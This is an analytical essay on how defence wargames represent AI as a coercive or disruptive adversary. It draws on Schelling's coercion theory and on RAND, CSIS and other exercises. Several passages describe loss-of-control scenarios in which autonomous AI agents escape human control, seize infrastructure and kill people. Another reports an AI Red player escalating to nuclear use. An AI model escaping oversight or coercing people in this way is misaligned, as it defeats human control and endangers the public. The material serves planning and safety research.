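# AI as a non-kinetic and coercive actor in defence wargames

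## Coercion, disruption and what a wargame assumes

In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Defence ministries, alliances and research institutes use wargames to practise decisions that would be too dangerous or costly to practise for real. Some designers now include advanced AI in these games and must decide what it can do. This premise, called the game's capability assumption, may go beyond what AI can do today.

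Some wargames use disruption scenarios, in which the AI causes damage or confusion but makes no demands. Critics call these chaos scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an example, the Robot Insurgency game at the US research organisation RAND, in which AI agents "without known motives" spread through the world's digital systems. In a coercion scenario, the AI, or a state using it, threatens harm to obtain something. Whether planners should assume that AI can hack, deceive, persuade and threaten well enough to extract concessions depends on evidence about AI, on what coercion requires of anyone who attempts it, and on what a game can establish.

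### Wargames and what they can show

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer, von Reiswitz, and his son wrote rules for representing tactical manoeuvres. Definitions still vary. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses the analyst Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a model of warfare that uses no actual forces and in which the decisions of players on opposing sides affect events and respond to them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) bases its definition on the same idea. The ministry set aside the formal NATO definition of the time because it left out the players' decisions.

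The players play governments, commanders or other actors, and the Red player (a person, a team or an AI system) plays the adversary. The scenario is the background story that puts them in a crisis. During the game, staff hand out injects, which are pieces of scenario information such as an intelligence report or news of a power cut. In the functional exercises covered by *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US federal emergency agency FEMA, controllers typically follow a master list of events to keep play within set bounds.

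Someone must then decide what follows from the players' moves, which wargamers call adjudication. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists four ways to do this: experts judge the outcome, the players agree on it, a model or simulation helps to determine it, or fixed rules determine it.

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a scenario, usually with light role-play and no detailed rules for outcomes. Robot Insurgency belongs to a RAND series that uses this format. In each exercise, 10 to 16 people talk through a crisis with a facilitator for two hours, over two turns that the designers wrote beforehand. Participants need no preparation, so RAND can repeat the exercise with many groups.

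Games of either kind can expose a bad plan. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34, and Britain reworked its mobilisation plans. Games also show how people reason under pressure, including what they ask first, which options they overlook and where they disagree.

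Wargames are poor guides to what will happen. Different players, or the same players on another day, choose differently in the same situation, so no run repeats another. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, and that a game which overstates a factor's effect can teach false lessons. Games also leave out what nobody thinks to include. Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that officers at the US Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so often that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks.

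### Force, threat and assurance

Kinetic action uses direct physical force, such as a missile strike. Non-kinetic action uses other means, such as hacking, deception, persuasion or economic pressure. The distinction is based on means rather than effects, so code that shuts down a water plant is non-kinetic even though it can kill people. Military gamers already have separate guidance on such means in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023).

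Whether an action is coercive is a separate question, and the standard treatment is *Arms and Influence* (1966) by the economist Thomas Schelling. Its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, contrasts taking what one wants with making someone else hand it over. Taking it requires brute force, which has to overcome the enemy's strength but can ignore what the enemy wants. Coercion makes the victim hand it over by exploiting what the victim wants and fears. It works best while the harm is still in reserve, because the victim complies to avoid more harm.

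Brute force and coercion can use the same instrument. A hacker who empties a bank's accounts has used something close to brute force, while one who locks the bank's files and demands payment for the key is coercing it. Brute force can accomplish only what needs no cooperation from the victim. An attacker who wants a law repealed, a fleet withdrawn or a treaty signed needs somebody on the other side to act.

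Schelling added that harm which coerces people at one level may be only an obstacle at another. The bombing of London in 1940 could frighten Londoners into fleeing or staying away from work. For Churchill's government it caused inefficiency, but fear of a few casualties was not going to change its decisions. So a game designer who writes that an AI has "terrorised the population" still has to decide what the cabinet will do.

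Not all officers are comfortable with this way of thinking. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), the word "coercion" has overtones of blackmail for them, and few see killing and dying as a form of communication. But a threat depends on communication. The victim has to know what the coercer wants and understand that the harm depends on their response.

In the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling divided coercion according to what it demands. Deterrence aims to keep someone from starting something. Compellence, a word he coined, aims to make someone act, or stop what they are already doing. The deterrer makes the threat and waits, and the forbidden act itself usually makes the limit clear. The compeller has to move first, set a deadline and make clear how much will be enough. The deadline must give the victim time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary.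 Often the compeller has to start the harm and continue it until the victim gives way, so the harm must be of a kind that can be stopped. Using AI to extract a concession would nearly always be compellence, which is harder than deterrence.

Credibility is the victim's belief that the coercer will carry out the threat. A coercer can have the power to hurt and still not be believed. Schelling recalled a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The mate laughs, because a dead man cannot tell them and the captive knows it. The captain is able to kill the captive, but the threat is not credible because doing so would lose him the information he wants.

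The other half of coercion is assurance, the target's confidence that the harm will stop, or never come, if it complies. Schelling thought that people accustomed to deterrence tend to forget it. "One more step and I shoot" works only because it implies that a person who stops won't be shot. Assurance is harder to give in compellence than in deterrence, since the target may suspect that a first concession will bring a second demand.

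One non-kinetic case combines these parts. In June 1945 French forces under de Gaulle occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The demand was definite, the French depended on the supplies, and Truman could resume them. According to Schelling, the message brought results.

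### When a target gives in

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, have a rational target ask two questions: how likely is the coercer to punish me if I resist, and how likely is it to hold back if I comply? A simple rule puts the two together. Let D be the size of the threatened harm, p the probability that it comes if the target refuses, q the probability that it comes even if the target complies, and V the cost of complying. Refusal then costs the target p × D on average, and compliance costs V + q × D. The target complies when compliance is cheaper, that is, when

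(p − q) × D > V

The left-hand side is the coercer's leverage, the extra harm that the target expects from refusing. Credibility raises p, and assurance lowers q. Because p and q are the target's estimates, a bluff that the target believes gives the coercer as much leverage as a real threat.

Suppose an attacker threatens a country's power grid with $100 billion of damage, and demands a concession that would cost the country $30 billion.

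| Situation | p | q | D ($bn) | Leverage ($bn) | Choice when V = $30bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable threat and believable promise | 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 | 70 | Comply |
| Same threat, doubtful promise | 0.8 | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | Refuse |
| Probable bluff | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | Refuse |
| Damage comes either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 | 0 | Refuse |
| Ten times the damage, either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0 | Refuse |

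In the last two rows, the attacker does its damage whatever the target does, so p equals q, the difference is zero, and no value of D produces leverage. Such an attacker may be extremely dangerous and may seize by force whatever it can reach, but the target gains nothing by giving in. Damage already done is also left out of the calculation, because neither giving in nor refusing can undo it, and it matters only as a sign of what may come next.

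Under this rule, a coercer can lose leverage as it grows stronger. Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a coercer's threats more believable and its promises less so, because a coercer that can win a fight can also return with further demands. If growing strength raises p from 0.6 to 0.95 but also raises q from 0.1 to 0.7, leverage falls from $50 billion to $25 billion, and the attacker loses a concession that it would have won when it was weaker. The theory does not determine how far p and q move in real cases, and that remains an open question.

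The researchers tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. In it, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. The researchers varied which country had the stronger forces in the region and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less so. They found the assurances more credible when China had kept its bargain with Vietnam, and were readier to accept the demand when they believed both the threats and the assurances. The researchers expect officials to lean the same way, but they surveyed only members of the public.

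The historical record roughly fits the theory. Pauly (2025) reports in *The Art of Coercion* that strong states get their way by coercion only about a third of the time, and attributes many of the failures to targets that expected punishment even if they complied. Cebul and colleagues cite Iraq in 2002–3, when Saddam Hussein had little reason to meet American demands if Washington meant to remove him anyway.

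The rule treats a government as one calculating mind and leaves out anger, pride and divisions within a cabinet, but it is still enough to reveal a common flaw in game design. If an inject announces the next blackout on schedule, whatever the players have answered, then p equals q by construction, and the scenario is one of disruption even if the AI issues threats.

### What "AI can coerce" means in a game

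Who makes the threat, and who could call it off, depends on the part that the AI plays.

When a state uses AI as a tool, the AI adds to what the government can do, but the government makes the demands and promises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) also treats AI as a tool. It describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about people misusing AI models to create new biological threats. A state that uses AI to coerce needs to keep control of it. If the state releases self-spreading code that it cannot recall, its promise to stop has little credibility.

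An AI acting as an independent adversary pursues its own aims, usually after a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, limit or stop it. To coerce people, it would have to make itself understood and its promises believed. Schelling thought that a compeller's assurances were hard to demonstrate in advance without a long record of keeping one's word, which a newly escaped system does not have. Threatening the AI in return would also be difficult, because hurting works only on a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose. Schelling remarked in 1966 that a threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle.

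An AI system acts as a stand-in when it takes a human player's seat and plays, say, the president of Red. NATO Allied Command Transformation holds that an exercise in which software makes the decisions is simulation-assisted analysis, not a wargame. Contributors to War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, reject that restriction. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and the players kept finding ways out of the crisis. When the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players escalated to nuclear use. The designers ran each version only a few times, and they say the runs cannot separate the effect of the objective from the models' own dispositions. The results are about how a model plays a role in a particular game. They are weak evidence of what an AI would attempt outside the game, and weaker evidence of whether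 a human cabinet would yield to it.

Even with the role settled, the phrase "AI can coerce" combines claims about capability, intention and the target's response. The first is that the system can do the task, such as breaking into a grid operator's network or imitating a minister's voice. The second is that the system, or the state behind it, would use that ability to make a demand. The third is that the target would yield. Schelling noted that military planners traditionally consider an enemy's capabilities and leave its intentions aside, a habit that works poorly when dealing with threats.

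None of these claims follows from another. A test in which an AI breaks into a network supports only the capability claim. A state may hold a capability for decades without threatening anyone with it. A good enough bluffer may win a concession without any capability if the target believes it has one, and this may be the easier route for a system that deceives well.

In most games, the designer decides the AI's capability and intention in advance, and the players decide only how the target responds. The game's premise is therefore a supposition, not a forecast. Smith and colleagues set their exercises just 12 to 18 months ahead, close enough that a scenario could be mistaken for a prediction, but they call artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at every intellectual task) hypothetical. If a designer tells players that an AI can black out a region and restore its power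 at will, and they concede, the game shows how those players responded once they accepted the premise, but gives no evidence that an AI could do this.

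## How designers write an AI capability into a game

Designers have at least five ways to turn an assumption about AI capability into something players can act on. They can change the numbers in a combat table, announce the capability as a fact, vary what different players know about it, let players develop it over several turns, or make an AI system one of the players. The choice determines who decides whether the AI succeeds, and only some of these methods let a target choose whether to give in.

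### Changing the combat statistics

Players in tactical wargames settle most fights by rolling dice against engagement statistics, which are tables of the chance that a given weapon hits or destroys a given target. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) added AI to a commercial tabletop game by rewriting its rules and statistics. Their RAND experiment covered ground battles between company-sized US and Russian forces and introduced remotely operated combat vehicles, fully autonomous ones, and vehicles whose AI gave a better picture of the battlefield. The rules also covered enemy countermeasures such as jamming. Participants played one baseline game and one game with the AI.

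Opponents could exploit the weaknesses of the remotely operated vehicles more easily than those of crewed or fully autonomous vehicles. Players sent robotic vehicles ahead as armed scouts, and often used them openly as bait. The tactic was not in the game's tables. Players with expendable vehicles came up with it, and results like this make such a game useful to people who write specifications for new equipment. Tarraf and colleagues recommend the method for that purpose because it brings soldiers and engineers together.

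The numbers are the weak point, because small changes in them compound. If the chance of destroying a target with one shot rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the target's chance of surviving three shots falls from 12.5 to 2.7 per cent. Still, a designer can defend an entry in the table, because engineers can fire the same gun at the same armour hundreds of times and count the hits. The result does not depend on what the target believes about the gunner's intentions. The figures for an unbuilt vehicle are partly guesses, but engineers can check them once it exists.

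Nobody has a comparable table for threats. A threat's success rate would depend on the demand, the threatened harm and the attacker's promises. Researchers cannot run repeated trials on a cabinet, and a cabinet that has faced one threat will judge the next one differently. Historical cases are a poor substitute because governments choose whom to threaten and tend to avoid threats they expect to fail. Persuasion is similarly difficult. Researchers can measure how far a message shifts survey answers, but the results may not apply to a minister, who has advisers, a party and usually some time to think.

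The main problem with using a die to decide whether an AI's demand succeeds is that the die replaces the players' decision, which a game about coercion is meant to reveal. If a designer took Pauly's estimate that strong states succeed at coercion about a third of the time, and let a demand succeed on a roll of five or six, the odds would also be the same for an apology as for a province, and the same whether or not the attacker could stop the harm.

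Hacking is harder to reduce to a table than gunnery, but easier than threats. Testers can count how often an AI breaks into a practice network, and a designer can put that rate in a table, adjusted for how real networks differ. But the entry would cover only the break-in, and the players would still have to decide whether to pay the attacker to stop.

### Announcing the capability as a fact

RAND's Day After exercises, which include Robot Insurgency, do not use tables. The writers decide what the AI can do before play begins, and staff present it in briefings. In Robot Insurgency, the players act as the Principals Committee, the group of senior US officials that advises the president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, the players receive intelligence reports and public information, question an expert, and discuss courses of action.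 In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again before reviewing their earlier answers. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

Notetakers record the questions players try to settle, the abilities they wish they had and the plans they find missing. The format is easy to repeat. Girven wrote in October 2025 that the series had reached 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. By July 2026, RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* put the number of runs in the hundreds.

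In this format the AI succeeds because the writers have decided that it does. When Robot Insurgency begins, the cyberattack has already worked. This suits a question about preparedness, since people can agree on what they would lack in a crisis without agreeing on how likely the crisis is. But it is poorly suited to a question about concessions, because the writers finish the second turn in advance and the same events follow whether the players concede or refuse. To test coercion, the writers would need to add a demand, write at least two versions of the second turn, and let the players' answer determine which one they get.

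A premise can also be too vague for players to understand it the same way. In *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on another scenario from the series, in which players in the same game defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently and their advice depended on their definitions.

Smith and colleagues set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead, but tell players to assume that technology and geopolitics have not changed much and that known vulnerabilities are about as serious as they are today. This assumption lets officials use what they already know, and a two-hour exercise with no preparation would hardly be possible without it. But it deserves more scrutiny than the game's other conditions, because it gives the attacker a year or more of progress in AI and the defenders none.

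A world in which an AI could take over power and water systems would probably differ from today's in other ways. Defenders would have had similar tools for finding and repairing flaws. Rival governments would have capable AI of their own, which they might use to help or to make matters worse. A game that ignores such differences could exaggerate the danger, but it could also understate it, because businesses and public services might by then depend more on AI and suffer more from losing it.

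Repair times can greatly affect an attacker's leverage. Suppose a blackout costs a country $5 billion a day, and refusing the attacker's demand raises the chance of a blackout by 70 percentage points. If repairs take 20 days, the blackout would do $100 billion of damage and the attacker's leverage is $70 billion, enough to extract a concession worth $30 billion. If better tools cut repairs to four days, the damage falls to $20 billion and the leverage to $14 billion, so the country refuses. Designers who keep today's repair times in a scenario are therefore assuming, without consulting anyone, that better tools won't weaken the threat.

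The frozen world also leaves out the attacker's record. An AI or a state with such a weapon might well have used it on a smaller scale before, and its earlier victims would know whether it kept its promises. Assurance depends on whether the attacker keeps its word, and without that history each player has to invent an answer.

### Giving players different information

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, used AI as an experimental variable in two tabletop exercises. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the exercises, which had 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. Each player acted as the leadership of Green State in a crisis with Purple State over a small country allied with Green. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The countries were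 fictional so that players would rely less on their opinions of real ones.

CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and told only one, through its intelligence estimate, how far Purple had built AI into its military and its decision-making. Everything else was identical, including Purple's moves, which followed a script unknown to the players, a setup wargamers call a 1.5-sided design. Over three rounds, Purple went from a crisis to a limited missile strike and then to strikes across the whole region.

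In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six options in each of four categories (diplomatic, informational, military and economic), graded by how far they would escalate the crisis. In the later rounds, players chose a military response, estimated the risk of nuclear escalation, and picked which part of Purple's command network to attack.

| What CSIS compared | Significant difference between the groups? |
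|---|---|
| Mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses (round 1) | No |
| How escalatory those responses were (round 1) | No |
| Which part of Purple's network to attack | No |
| Estimated risk of nuclear escalation (round 2) | No |
| Estimated risk of nuclear escalation (round 3) | No |
| Strength of the conventional military response (round 3) | Yes: stronger when Purple's AI was unknown |

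CSIS's sample is too small to justify its conclusions that AI will support strategy without fundamentally changing it, and that the result contradicts claims that AI is inherently escalatory. If the groups were nearly equal in size, each had 14 or 15 people. If half of one group chose a military response, more than nine in ten of the other would have to choose it for a standard statistical test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference. The test would probably miss a smaller effect, even one that would matter a great deal in a real crisis. Players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive player could have changed several answers.

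The two groups may have differed in ways the averages don't show. In the opening round, players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest grade of response ten times, while players who did not know chose it four times. Those who did not know chose a middling grade more often, 23 times to 14. CSIS interprets their stronger responses as probing by players who were unsure what Purple's systems could do and wanted to find out.

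The one significant result is also uncertain. There is about a one in four chance that at least one of six independent comparisons would look significant at the 5 per cent level even if there were no real differences. These problems are common in the field. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that most wargames presented as analytic have too few runs and controls to support their claims. CSIS itself calls for more players, more of them from outside the United States, and more levels of AI capability.

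The experiment's other problem, which more players would not solve, is that it varied what the two groups knew about Purple's AI rather than how strong that AI was. Purple's moves followed a script, so its AI never did anything that could succeed or fail. The result is therefore about uncertainty over a rival's capability, and does not show that greater capability would leave strategy unchanged.

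The script also weakened Purple's threats. After its limited strike, Purple threatened broader attacks if Green or its ally responded. These attacks came in the next round whatever Green chose, so restraint could not prevent them.

An experiment on coercion could use most of this design. Both groups would face the same AI and the same demand, but only one would learn that the attacker had stopped attacking an earlier victim that complied. The menu would need an option to accept the demand. Cebul and colleagues varied an attacker's record this way in a much larger survey.

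### Letting players develop the capability

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI, players must acquire an AI capability before they can use it. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe the game's first two years, when they ran more than 30 events. At first players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. They spied on rivals, interfered with digital systems and online public debate, and defended against the same actions. AI for hacking, manipulation and disinformation came up in play. A game lasted four to eight turns, each covering a year or two.

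The facilitator decided what worked, sometimes with the help of a random number generator, and announced the results in a "world update" before the next turn. The results therefore depended heavily on one person's view of the world. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, AGI in existence and China about to found a small city on Mars. The facilitator had determined both the pace of technology and the effects of the players' actions. Avin and colleagues try to correct for the facilitator's influence in the discussion afterwards, when players can record objections to how their moves were resolved.

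They then gave the game more structure. Eight players represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, Alphabet and Tencent. A technology tree shows which discoveries lead to others, and each discovery brings products and capabilities that players can develop in public or in secret. Every organisation has a limited supply of AI talent and rolls one die for each unit it assigns to a project. If, for illustration, a project succeeded when any die showed a six, one unit of talent would give a 17 per cent chance of success, three units 42 per cent and six units 67 per cent. Assigning more talent improves a player's odds but does not guarantee success, and rivals have to guess what the player is working on.

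*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games. In the version it describes, the technology tree includes cyber abilities, and the game scores soft, hard and cyber power separately. Facilitators use judgement and dice to decide what happens when players use what they have built.

The tree and the dice determine whether a player invents a tool, but people decide how the other side responds. Each turn includes time for negotiation, so a player with a new cyber ability can threaten another player, who can pay, refuse or call the bluff. Players can develop abilities in secret, so they can also threaten to use ones they do not have. The tables, briefings and scripts in the other games do not allow this kind of bargaining, so development over turns is the most promising of the five devices for studying concessions.

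Some evidence suggests that role-play improves predictions. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which participants tried to predict decisions made in real conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they tried to imagine themselves in another person's position, while groups that took the roles and interacted came much closer to the actual decisions. But the abilities of the parties to those past conflicts could be described, whereas the abilities in Intelligence Rising are suppositions, and many of its players know little about their roles. Avin and colleagues found that most people have some idea of what a US president wants, but fewer know what drives the head of an AI laboratory.

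The designers also make AI progress fast so that players reach the difficult decisions before the session ends. So even if powerful cyber abilities appear in game after game, that is not evidence that they will appear soon in the real world. Avin and colleagues also encourage unlikely moves, asking that about one action in ten be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening. This helps to find possibilities that planners have missed, but it makes the games a poor basis for estimating how often anything would happen.

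One rule in the 2019 version favours disruption over coercion. It combines the harmful side effects of AI into a single measure of global instability called "world chaos". This harm affects everyone, and no single player can offer to withdraw it. To give a player leverage, the facilitator has to specify damage to a particular country and whether the attacker can stop it.

RAND has built two games about competition between states over AGI. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes Tsunami, a game about national leaders who develop AGI and bring it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a narrower game about when the United States or China might use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow the other's progress.

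The AI in Breakwater is both what players compete for and what they hack. An attack that wrecks a data centre delays the rival whatever its leaders want, so it is close to what Schelling called brute force. It would become coercion if the attacker offered to stop in return for a pause in development, and players can make that bargain only if the rules let them carry it out. RAND also uses the game to study how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks players take. A leader who expects a rival to reach AGI next year has more reason to strike than one who expects it in a decade. A designer who sets a fast pace of development may therefore cause some of the aggression seen in play.

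### Giving an AI system the adversary's seat

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an AI system play Russia in a crisis with NATO. The Blue team was made up of 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform escorted by the Northern Fleet had anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, and the players had to decide whether it was a commercial venture or a military encroachment. They had 30 minutes each turn to reach a majority position. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, although individual countries could still act.

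The Red player was ChatGPT 4.0, an off-the-shelf model that OpenAI had already superseded. The designers wrote a long prompt that assigned weights to Russian institutions, the largest to the Putin regime, and set a penalty for escalation. The penalty averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. Events could shift the weights slightly; for example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. The model then had to produce one national decision. A gamemaster checked the decision for obvious errors and impossibilities but did not rewrite it.

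When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coast guard vessels, a protest at the UN Security Council and a ban on exports of Arctic crude oil. It also used staged film that made the boarding look like aggression, and underwater operations that Russia could deny. The game worked as a way to find out where an alliance might divide, because the attachés split between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

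The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged the model's behaviour coherent and recognised its preference for ambiguity and deniable action. They also found it too orderly. It never made a nuclear threat, took a disproportionate step or acted as if the other side would back down first. Its Russia had no broken equipment, corruption or garbled reports. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to such models' tendency to give reasonable, consensus-style answers.

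The model made factual mistakes as well. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime convention that does not provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out. It also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy.

Two of the complaints bear on coercion. Reviewers could not always tell what outcome the model's moves were meant to achieve, and some participants thought its pressure rose regardless of what NATO did. A target in that position does not know what would satisfy the adversary and has no reason to think a concession would bring relief. The model caused difficulty and disagreement, but it gave NATO little to comply with. Wolfe recommends giving the next version a defined objective from the start.

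The experts judged whether the AI's behaviour was plausible. No human team played Russia in the same scenario for comparison, and Wolfe acknowledges that an AI adversary's behaviour is hard to validate.

Even a perfect score would measure how well ChatGPT 4.0, with a particular prompt, can imitate a government. The Russia in this game had warships, oil and television, but no advanced AI. Suppose the scenario gave it an AI able to shut down Norway's power grid. The model playing Red would write an order to use it, and the scenario or the gamemaster would determine whether the grid shut down. The model's own hacking skill would not affect the result. A weak model can therefore play the owner of a powerful weapon, and a stronger model might improve Red's moves without making the imagined weapon more realistic.

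For the same reason, the model's restraint is not evidence that an advanced AI would avoid threats. The prompt penalised escalation, and the AI players in the War on the Rocks experiment behaved very differently once Red had a new objective.

Some designers are giving AI systems more of the game to run. The CIA (2025) describes Snow Globe, a system in which language models can play roles, create unexpected injects and adjudicate moves in open-ended games. If one model both orders a cyberattack and adjudicates its effects, the capability assumption is implicit in the model's output, and no designer has written it down. Players can question that assumption only if somebody prompts the model for reasons and records them.

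## Games in which the AI itself is the adversary

In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, players spend the first turn trying to work out who has attacked the United States, and learn in the second that it was an AI. Smith and colleagues ran the game four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including seven from the senior rank that the players portrayed. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, 15 of them junior. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, while the third run had only one official and nine junior analysts among its 12 players. A request that came up in all four runs therefore came from quite different groups, although the designers made small changes to the scenario as they went along.

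### What happens in Robot Insurgency

The game opens in late 2025 or early 2026 with a large cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the equipment that runs water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

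All four groups argued about who had launched the attack, because the answer determined what to do about China, and the United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it. If Beijing was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the AI spread.

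In turn 2, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer-controlled systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have no known motives and do not communicate with the players.

The players' main requests over the two turns were practical:

| What players asked for | Runs in which it came up | What it was for |
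|---|---|---|
| Faster attribution of AI-enabled attacks | 4 | Choosing between confronting China and working with it |
| Targeted shutdowns | 4 | Stopping infected machines without stopping everything |
| Backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care | 4 | Recovering when the main systems are beyond repair |
| A private channel to Beijing about rogue AI | 4 | Coordinating a response to a global threat |
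| Means of counterattack | 4 | Attacking the agents themselves |
| Plans for addressing the public | 2 | Preventing panic and guiding what civilians do |
| Secure communications | 1 | Replacing networks that the agents have probably compromised |

Targeted shutdowns raised the most practical questions. Players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, how the government would coordinate with the companies that make and run them, or whether an off switch would work on a machine the AI had already compromised. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines. Proposed counterattacks ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Many doubted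 that any response would work well once the agents had spread so far.

All of this would help against an attacker that causes disruption, but none of it addresses coercion, because the agents make no demands. Players never have to decide whether to make a concession, open negotiations or believe a promise. Nothing they could offer would reduce the harm, so under the decision rule for coercion the agents have no leverage, however many people they kill, and Robot Insurgency is a disruption scenario.

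Even so, the players wanted to know the agents' goals, which they had to guess in turn 2 before they could recommend a response. They asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motives and psychology so that they could communicate with it, and for a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Although the scenario gave them nobody to talk to, some players evidently saw communication as part of the problem they had to solve. Smith and colleagues do not say how many groups asked for contact, and wanting to talk to an attacker does not imply being willing to pay it.

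### Why RAND wrote it this way

Smith and colleagues wanted one scenario to cover both loss of control and a large cyberattack that uses AI, with or without a state behind it. They considered the two risks related because an escaped AI would at first have to act through computer systems. They emphasised loss of control because people often describe its potential harm as very large, although it is unclear what form that harm would take. They do not explain why the agents make no demands. Their ideas for later runs include giving players better attribution tools, or infrastructure that earlier investment has made more secure. These changes would affect what the defenders can do but would not give the agents an aim.

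As a precaution, RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* accepts as technically credible that AI could match or exceed human abilities. It argues that planning on the opposite assumption would leave the United States without ideas if such a system arrived. This is a good reason to plan for a capable AI, but it does not show what goals that AI would have.

How close such a system is is disputed. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control.

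### Whether RAND's other scenarios contain demands

RAND has also combined the results of 26 games on loss of control, played between June 2025 and February 2026. Each game used one of five scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one set in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula. The games covered more than an escaped AI, since players had to get through a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse.

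The Business and Civil Society scenario, for example, is about economic disruption. Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) analysed it together with the Economic Crisis scenario. Their players worried about mass unemployment and about a few AI companies becoming powerful enough to resist governments. Any pressure on a government in Business and Civil Society would more likely come from a company than from an AI.

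RAND's summary of the 26 games mentions no demand by an AI in any of the five scenarios. But it does not describe the plot of Remote Control, a title that could equally fit an AI that holds equipment hostage or one that only breaks it. RAND's summaries also focus on themes that recur across games, so they could omit a bargain that only one group considered. The absence of demands is therefore certain for Robot Insurgency but only likely for the other four scenarios.

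In the Two Moonshots scenario, as Girven describes it, a US company announces that it has achieved AGI, and the company rather than the AI asks Washington for immediate support.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In turn 2, an equally capable rival model appeared with few safety restrictions and open weights, so anyone could download and run it.

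Like the players of Robot Insurgency, the officials could not assess the AI without relying on its developer, and they did not know how exposed their infrastructure was. They also had to decide when a growing number of attacks becomes a national crisis, a problem that Robot Insurgency removes by starting with 26 deaths. Without an agreed threshold, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

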